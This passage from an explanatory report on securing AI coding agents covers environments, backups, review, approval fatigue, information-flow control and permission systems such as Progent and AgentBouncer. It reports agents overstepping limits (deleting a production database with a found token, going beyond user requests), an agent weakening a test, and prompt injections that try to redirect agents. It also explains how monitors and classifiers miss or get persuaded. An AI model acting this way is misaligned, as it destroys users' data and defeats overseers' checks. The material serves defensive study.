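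#### Separate environments and read-only replicas

A development environment protects production only if the agent has no credential for production. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent found a token that worked on both. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) describes another deletion, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one. Clearer names might have helped, but if production had rejected the agent's login, the deletion would have failed despite the confusion.

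After the SaaStr deletion, Replit introduced separate databases for development and production. Developers still have to publish changes from development to production, so a harmful change made in development can reach production too. Replit warns in its documentation that publishing some database changes needs careful planning to avoid downtime or data loss.

Some tasks, such as finding out why a customer's order failed, need real data. For these, an agent can use a login for a read-only replica, which is a copy of a database that receives updates from the original but accepts no changes from its users. The agent can then investigate the order but can't delete it. The agent can still leak the customer's address, so its access should exclude any columns the task doesn't need. The replica also can't serve as a backup, because it normally copies deletions from the original.

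#### Backups and reversible operations

A backup is most useful when the agent can't delete it. At PocketOS, one API call appeared to remove the data and its backups. In a post that Readwise reproduces, the founder wrote that Railway stored volume backups in the volume itself and that the latest backup he could recover was three months old. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that the company couldn't fully recover the data from those months.

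In later accounts, Abdelwahab says that Railway recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another location. PocketOS's customers still lost access to bookings while people were arriving to collect cars. In the incident Antipov describes, backups saved only part of the data.

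Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to the API. An operation like this, called a soft delete, works in three steps:

1. The service marks the data for deletion and records when it will remove it.
2. Until then, the owner can cancel the deletion.
3. If nobody cancels it, the service removes the data.

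The delay protects against an agent's mistakes without anyone having to predict them. It helps only if the owner notices in time and the agent's token cannot skip the delay. Alice should also practise restoring a backup herself, since SaaStr's agent was wrong about whether a restore was possible.

Undoing an action doesn't reverse disclosure. Alice can delete a public issue that contains her source code, but not the copies other people made. She can replace a leaked password, but Roy's group has no such remedy if its unpublished model leaks. Undo is also limited for edits, since reversing a bad one restores the code but doesn't refund the customers who paid the wrong price.

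#### Review before merge

Review is the main protection against harmful edits. Alice can configure GitHub so that nobody can merge code into the main branch without her approval, and deny the agent access to the account she uses to approve changes. She then sees the changed test before it affects customers.

She may still miss it in a long list of changes. She can run the tests from the last approved version against the agent's new code. The original test would then fail even if the agent had changed its own copy. When a test needs to change, she can review that change separately. For a new dependency, she should check who maintains the package and what its installation script does, as well as the line in `package.json`.

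Review before a merge comes too late to prevent some harm. A public branch reveals its contents as soon as the agent pushes it, and a CI workflow may run code from the branch before anyone has looked at it. An API call that deletes a volume doesn't go through a merge. Railway offers a check similar to merge review for some hosting changes. Abdelwahab calls these staged changes, and they have no effect until the user deploys them.

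#### Approval for irreversible actions

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that coding agents typically ask before they run terminal commands, open files outside the workspace or delete files. Deleting a volume at a hosting provider may not look like any of these. In the PocketOS case, the agent sent an ordinary web request that contained the word `volumeDelete` and an identifier. A harness that asked only before running the usual file-deletion commands would have missed it.

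A prompt with that text might not have helped either. The agent believed it was deleting a staging volume, and a person who saw only the identifier could easily have believed the same. A useful prompt would read "Delete the production database for PocketOS". Railway, as the provider, can tell what the identifier refers to, but the harness may not be able to, so Railway is in a better position to ask for confirmation. It should require one that the agent can't give with its own token.

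### Tracking where data came from

A different approach, information-flow control, is to attach labels to data and check them before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the FIDES system, which uses two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may see it.

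When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes on the restrictions of both. Suppose Alice and Ben may read a design document, while Alice and Carla may read a customer report. Only Alice may read a summary that uses both:

```
{Alice, Ben} ∩ {Alice, Carla} = {Alice}
```

A policy can then block anyone else from receiving the summary. Likewise, if either source is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too, and a policy can stop it from influencing an important action.

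FIDES stores untrusted data in variables and gives the main model only their names. Otherwise, one untrusted email would make the agent's whole conversation untrusted and block much of its later work. If the main model needs information from a variable, a second model without tools reads the contents and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates the plan from the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes the design. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to summarise a bug report for Ben, the program might look like this:

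```python
report = read_issue(12)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this report", report)
send_message("ben@shop.example", summary)
```

The quarantined model can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Malicious text in the report could make the summary false, but it couldn't change Ben's address or add a fourth line to the program. If Ben weren't permitted to read the report, the interpreter wouldn't send the message.

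Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks and prompt injections. FIDES stopped every attack with suitable policies, but practical attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES, when the policies were switched off, so the labels did not protect the agent on their own. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a simple agent under the same kind of enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. Both models are now old, and these results are weak evidence about coding agents that run whole test suites.

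#### Influence that the labels miss

A value can reveal information even when no program copies it. This example sets a variable according to an untrusted report:

```python
urgent = False
if "urgent" in report:
    urgent = True
```

If the word is absent, the last line never runs and `urgent` keeps its original trusted label, even though the report determined its value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this gap in CaMeL and notes that FIDES also doesn't track secrets through this kind of choice. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and has the same gap. It also lets untrusted data determine which of the plan's existing branches runs.

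*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with a newer tracker, NeuroTaint. In 40 scenarios where untrusted data influenced an action indirectly, FIDES detected 17 and NeuroTaint 37. In 140 scenarios where the data had no influence, FIDES gave 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint one. The paper introduces NeuroTaint and uses its own scenarios, so an independent test might show a smaller difference. NeuroTaint also gave false alarms in all 14 scenarios where several sources covered the same topic.

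Labels also have to stay attached to data at every step. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that they disappear once a value enters the model's conversation, for example in a summary. *CONTINUITY* (2026) adds that a tracker doesn't automatically check every exit data can leave through. `npm test` is a particular problem for Alice's agent because it may read hundreds of files and return one block of text. Unless the tracker can follow data inside the test program, it has to give the whole block the strictest label of any file the program could have read.

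That would make information-flow control awkward for Roy's solver. If every error message inherits the label of the protected models, the agent can't see any error messages. A rule that releases the messages can also release lines of the models quoted in them, so it would have to do the same filtering as Roy's broker.

A policy based only on where data came from would have allowed the PocketOS deletion. No published account mentions an attacker, and the agent seems to have acted on a wrong guess about data from its own company. Costa and colleagues note that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, and that the consequences can be similar to those of an attack.

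The same applies to the weakened test. If the agent changed it to follow an instruction in a downloaded package's comments, the tracker could mark the edit as untrusted and hold it for review. But a coding agent reads other people's code and documentation during almost every task, so a strict policy would hold most of its useful edits too. If the agent weakened the test on its own, the labels would show nothing wrong.

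## What strict rules cost, and policies fitted to the task

A strict policy can delay useful edits, make tasks fail, increase model costs and produce prompts that people stop reading. Commey's prototype, for example, couldn't create a virtual environment.

### Twelve agents under three policies

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what such limits cost in failed tasks and money. They tested 12 pairs of a model and a harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work such as compiling old software and repairing a Git repository. Each pair attempted each task three times at each of three policy levels:

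- **Control:** The agent runs as root, the account with full control of a Linux machine, and can connect to any site.
- **Non-root:** The agent runs as an ordinary user. Nothing else changes.
- **Strictest:** The agent is an ordinary user who can't gain further rights. It can connect to 205 listed domains, plus its own model's provider, and can write only to the workspace, temporary folders and a few folders that the harness needs.

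Nobody told the agents about the limits, which appeared as ordinary error messages. All 12 pairs did worse at the strictest level. Success fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. Five of the pairs show how much the results varied:

| Model and harness | Success, control | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Rise in cost, control to strictest |
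|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21.4% |

Grok 4.5's success fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. A team that chose a model by its unrestricted score could be surprised by either change once restrictions apply.

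Most of the drop in success came from giving up root. Averaged over the 12 pairs, success was about 74% at the control level, 61% for an ordinary user and 59% at the strictest level. Alice's agent already runs under her ordinary account, so the step from ordinary user to the strictest level is closer to her situation, and it lowered success by only about two points. The steps overlap, though, because an ordinary user already can't write to most system folders.

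### How the restricted runs failed

Seven tasks became impossible at the strictest level. Six required the agent to write to a protected location, such as `/usr/local/bin`, and the seventh needed a file from a site outside the 205 domains. Davidovich and colleagues showed that the other 82 were still solvable, using the benchmark's own solutions for 50 and writing new ones for 32. On these 82 tasks, the drop in success rate ranged from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.

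A few of the remaining failures came from the benchmark's checking programs. In one task, agents built the database program SQLite in the workspace, but the checker searched only the usual system locations. With a corrected checker, success on that task at the strictest level rose from 0% to 80.6%. The main results use the original checkers, so they slightly overstate the losses.

The runs on the 82 solvable tasks ended like this:

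| Outcome | Control | Strictest |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

When a rule blocked them, agents rarely gave up and instead looked for workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source when they couldn't install it. To study this, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per policy on each of two tasks. Stricter rules roughly tripled the median cost on both tasks. Success held steady on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

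The losses were also fairly predictable. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 whose original solution still worked, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. Alice can make the same check before she hands over a task by running her usual install, build and test commands under the policy. If one fails, the agent will probably spend time and money on the same obstacle.

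Blocked network connections caused the most repetition. A run that hit a blocked connection recorded 10.5 network refusals on average, compared with 1.4 for a run that lacked a privilege. Some of these came from package installers retrying automatically. Alice could list the permitted hosts in `CLAUDE.md` so that the agent doesn't have to discover them by trial and error, though the study didn't test whether this helps.

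The study ran only three trials per task and gave no confidence intervals for the pairs, so small differences between pairs mean little. The strictest level changed the network, file and privilege limits together, so the results don't show their separate effects. All the evidence comes from one benchmark, and Accomplish AI, the researchers' employer, paid for the study.

The agents could also read every file that ordinary permissions allowed, so the results don't show how much hiding secrets, the main purpose of Alice's policy, would hinder them. The researchers didn't test whether the limits stop attacks.

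### Approval fatigue

A policy can use an ask rule, which prompts the user for approval instead of denying the action. But if nearly every prompt is about a harmless command, people learn to approve without reading. This approval fatigue gradually makes the ask rule work like an allow rule, except that the user still has to click.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so neither figure proves that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, so they do object to some kinds of request. All three figures are self-reported by Anthropic.

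An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives more direct evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and one prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default.

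The best remedy is to show fewer approval prompts. Anthropic says sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands inside the sandbox can run without approval. Anthropic doesn't say whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. An ask rule works best for rare and important actions, such as `git push`, where a prompt is unusual enough to get attention.

### The settings developers use

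Fatigue may also explain some of the permission rules that people write. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for Bash. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, with a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, which is almost as broad because an interpreter can run any program. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with allow rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

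Auto mode ignores such broad allow rules because they would let commands skip its classifier. Anthropic gives no figures for deny rules, so its data doesn't show how many users protect even their SSH keys.

Outside researchers mostly see only what developers publish. Madatha analysed 10,008 GitHub repositories and found agent configuration files in 8.45% of them. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same team, which found that most repositories use only context files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which hold instructions. Developers' personal permission settings normally stay on their own machines.

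*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files to find how many of their written security rules Claude Code could enforce. A program extracted 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must" and "never", and a model classified 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 extracts.

Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to match. For example, a deny rule can enforce "never run `npm publish`", but no built-in rule can enforce "never commit secrets", because Claude Code's path and command patterns don't examine what a commit contains. The extraction method missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of complete files. Yan also didn't check whether developers had switched on the matching controls, so the study measures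 what they asked for, not the settings in force.

### A policy for one session

Some rules suit only one kind of task, such as Alice's ban on editing tests during a repair. She can put her rules for repairs in their own file, `repair.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Edit(tests/**)", "Edit(package.json)"]
  }
}
```

She then starts the session with `claude --settings repair.json`. The file adds to the default-deny policy but can't cancel any of its deny rules.

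Writing a policy for a kind of task that Alice repeats takes little effort, but writing a separate policy file for every request takes too much, so researchers have tried having a model write the policies.

### Progent: rules that a model writes

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a policy for each request. The policy's rules allow or forbid tool calls based on the tool's name and arguments. Progent checks the forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

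In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email:

1. A model receives the request and the list of tools. It writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent messages on the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding three permissions, for reading recent emails, looking up the account and sending a Slack message.
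3. A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, finds that the new policy allows more than the old one. Progent therefore needs approval before it applies the change.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits messages to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
5. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. If the injection also fools the model into proposing such a rule, the solver detects the new permission and Progent asks for approval.

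The solver's test compares two sets. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the current policy allows and *A(P′)* is the set under the proposed policy, Progent applies the change automatically only when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*.

A proposal that removes ten permissions and adds one fails this test, so the agent's permissions can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

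Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, now an old model, as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of prompt injections, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agent did its ordinary tasks about as well with Progent as without it.

In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates came from the rules the model wrote. On AgentDojo, the first policy, without updates, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates there would have needed approval, which should help reduce approval fatigue.

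#### When the policy writer is wrong

If the model grants too little, the agent fails or asks for more access. If the first policy grants too much, the solver can't detect the mistake, because it only checks whether a new policy expands the old one, not whether the policy fits the task.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver in the current version keeps Progent from doing this silently, but a user who approves the looser rules without reading them removes that protection. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only allowed calls, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product.

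Progent works well for tools whose arguments are informative, such as a message's recipient. It works less well for shell commands, because a rule that allows `npm test` has the same gap as Alice's first allow rule.

### AgentBouncer: a decision on each request

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) moves the decision to allow or refuse an action from the tool call to the system call. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. The kernel pauses each relevant request until AgentBouncer allows or refuses it, so a refused action never takes effect. The same check applies to requests from programs that the agent's command starts.

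AgentBouncer takes these steps:

1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the same session.
2. It checks a fixed profile, which contains 60 allow rules for common needs such as reading system libraries. Users can add deny rules.
3. It checks whether the model has already approved a folder that contains the requested file.
4. If none of these settles the matter, it asks a model, called the arbiter. The arbiter sees the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's explanation for the call and the request itself.

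The arbiter judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It refuses anything unsafe. If the need is unclear, it must be more certain that the request is safe before approving it. Joos and Pradel give the example of a write to `~/.bashrc`, which is reasonable if the user asked the agent to change the shell's search path but suspicious if the task is to update a README.

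Network requests go through a proxy that decrypts HTTPS, so the arbiter can also see the address and the contents of most of them.

The AgentBouncer test combined 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them, for 340 attacks in total, while the agent worked on real GitHub issues. In one attack, a tool presented as a patch checker also tried to delete `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent still solved the issue.

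| | No supervision | AgentBouncer | Fixed profile without the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 99.41% | 10.59% | 0% |
| Tasks solved when there was no attack | 71.47% | 72.94% | 8.24% |

The small rise in solved tasks is probably due to chance. AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task. The added cost is low because the arbiter made only about 8 of the roughly 28,000 decisions in each task, while the profile and earlier decisions settled the rest. The added time is more noticeable because an unsupervised task took about 60 seconds.

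The last column understates how useful fixed rules can be, because this profile didn't let the agent write to the project at all. Alice's policy does, so it would allow far more work. AgentSpec, a system with handwritten rules for tool calls, is a fairer comparison. It let 28.82% of attacks succeed and caused 25.87% of harmless tool calls to fail, largely because one rule refused every command that ran Python.

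#### When the arbiter is wrong or misled

AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed as a result. Programs can often work without the refused file. For example, `ls` looks up user names in `/etc/passwd`, and if it can't open that file, it prints numeric user IDs instead.

Most of the 36 successful attacks did something that wasn't clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The arbiter also missed some harmful actions because it lacked information. It couldn't see what a program was writing to `~/.bashrc`, and 5 of the 20 attacks on that file succeeded.

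One mistake can also affect later requests. In one run, the arbiter approved a harmless read under `/sys`, a folder of system information, and extended the approval to the whole folder. A malicious tool then read another file there without the arbiter making a new decision.

AgentBouncer hides tool results from the arbiter, so hostile text in a file can't reach it directly. The text can still influence the agent's explanation or appear in the task description. Attacks that added text to the task succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the others. The added text presented the attack as a necessary step in the work, and text written to fool the arbiter might succeed more often. Joos and Pradel tested only one agent.

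### What auto mode's classifier sees

Claude Code's auto mode also judges actions live, but its classifier reviews tool calls before they run, not individual system calls. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but, like AgentBouncer, leaves out tool results. It also leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. Anthropic found that including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Joos and Pradel keep the explanation because it gives the reason for a tool call, but this leaves the arbiter open to persuasion.

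In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, though with so small a sample the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user as having agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch.

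Auto mode also allows edits inside the project without running the classifier, except on protected paths. The classifier would therefore not check an edit that changed the expected result in Alice's test from 15 to 8.

### Fixed rules, generated rules and live judgement

| | Fixed rules | Generated rules | Live judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, in advance | A model, for each task | A model, for each new request |
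| Predictability | The same request always gets the same answer | Predictable once written, but the same task may get different rules next time | The same request may get different answers in different sessions |
| Effort | Someone writes, tests and updates the rules | Someone approves expansions | Little, but tasks take longer |
| Typical mistake | A missing rule, or one that blocks needed work | A permission that the task doesn't need | Approval of an action that looks harmless or authorised |
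| How long a mistake lasts | Until someone corrects the rule | Until the task ends or the model narrows the policy | One request, or the whole session if the system saves the decision |

Fixed rules are the easiest to check. Alice can test hers with a dummy file and expect the same result tomorrow, as long as the software doesn't change, whereas testing a model's judgement gives only a success rate.

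The three methods also work together, provided that the models can't override the fixed rules. Progent's fixed rules take priority over those its model writes, and auto mode applies the user's deny rules before it runs the classifier. Alice can therefore deny access to `~/.ssh` in every session, because none of her tasks needs the agent to read her keys. She can add the rules in `repair.json` when she wants a repair, and leave requests such as a change to `~/.bashrc` to the model, because whether to allow them depends on what she asked for.
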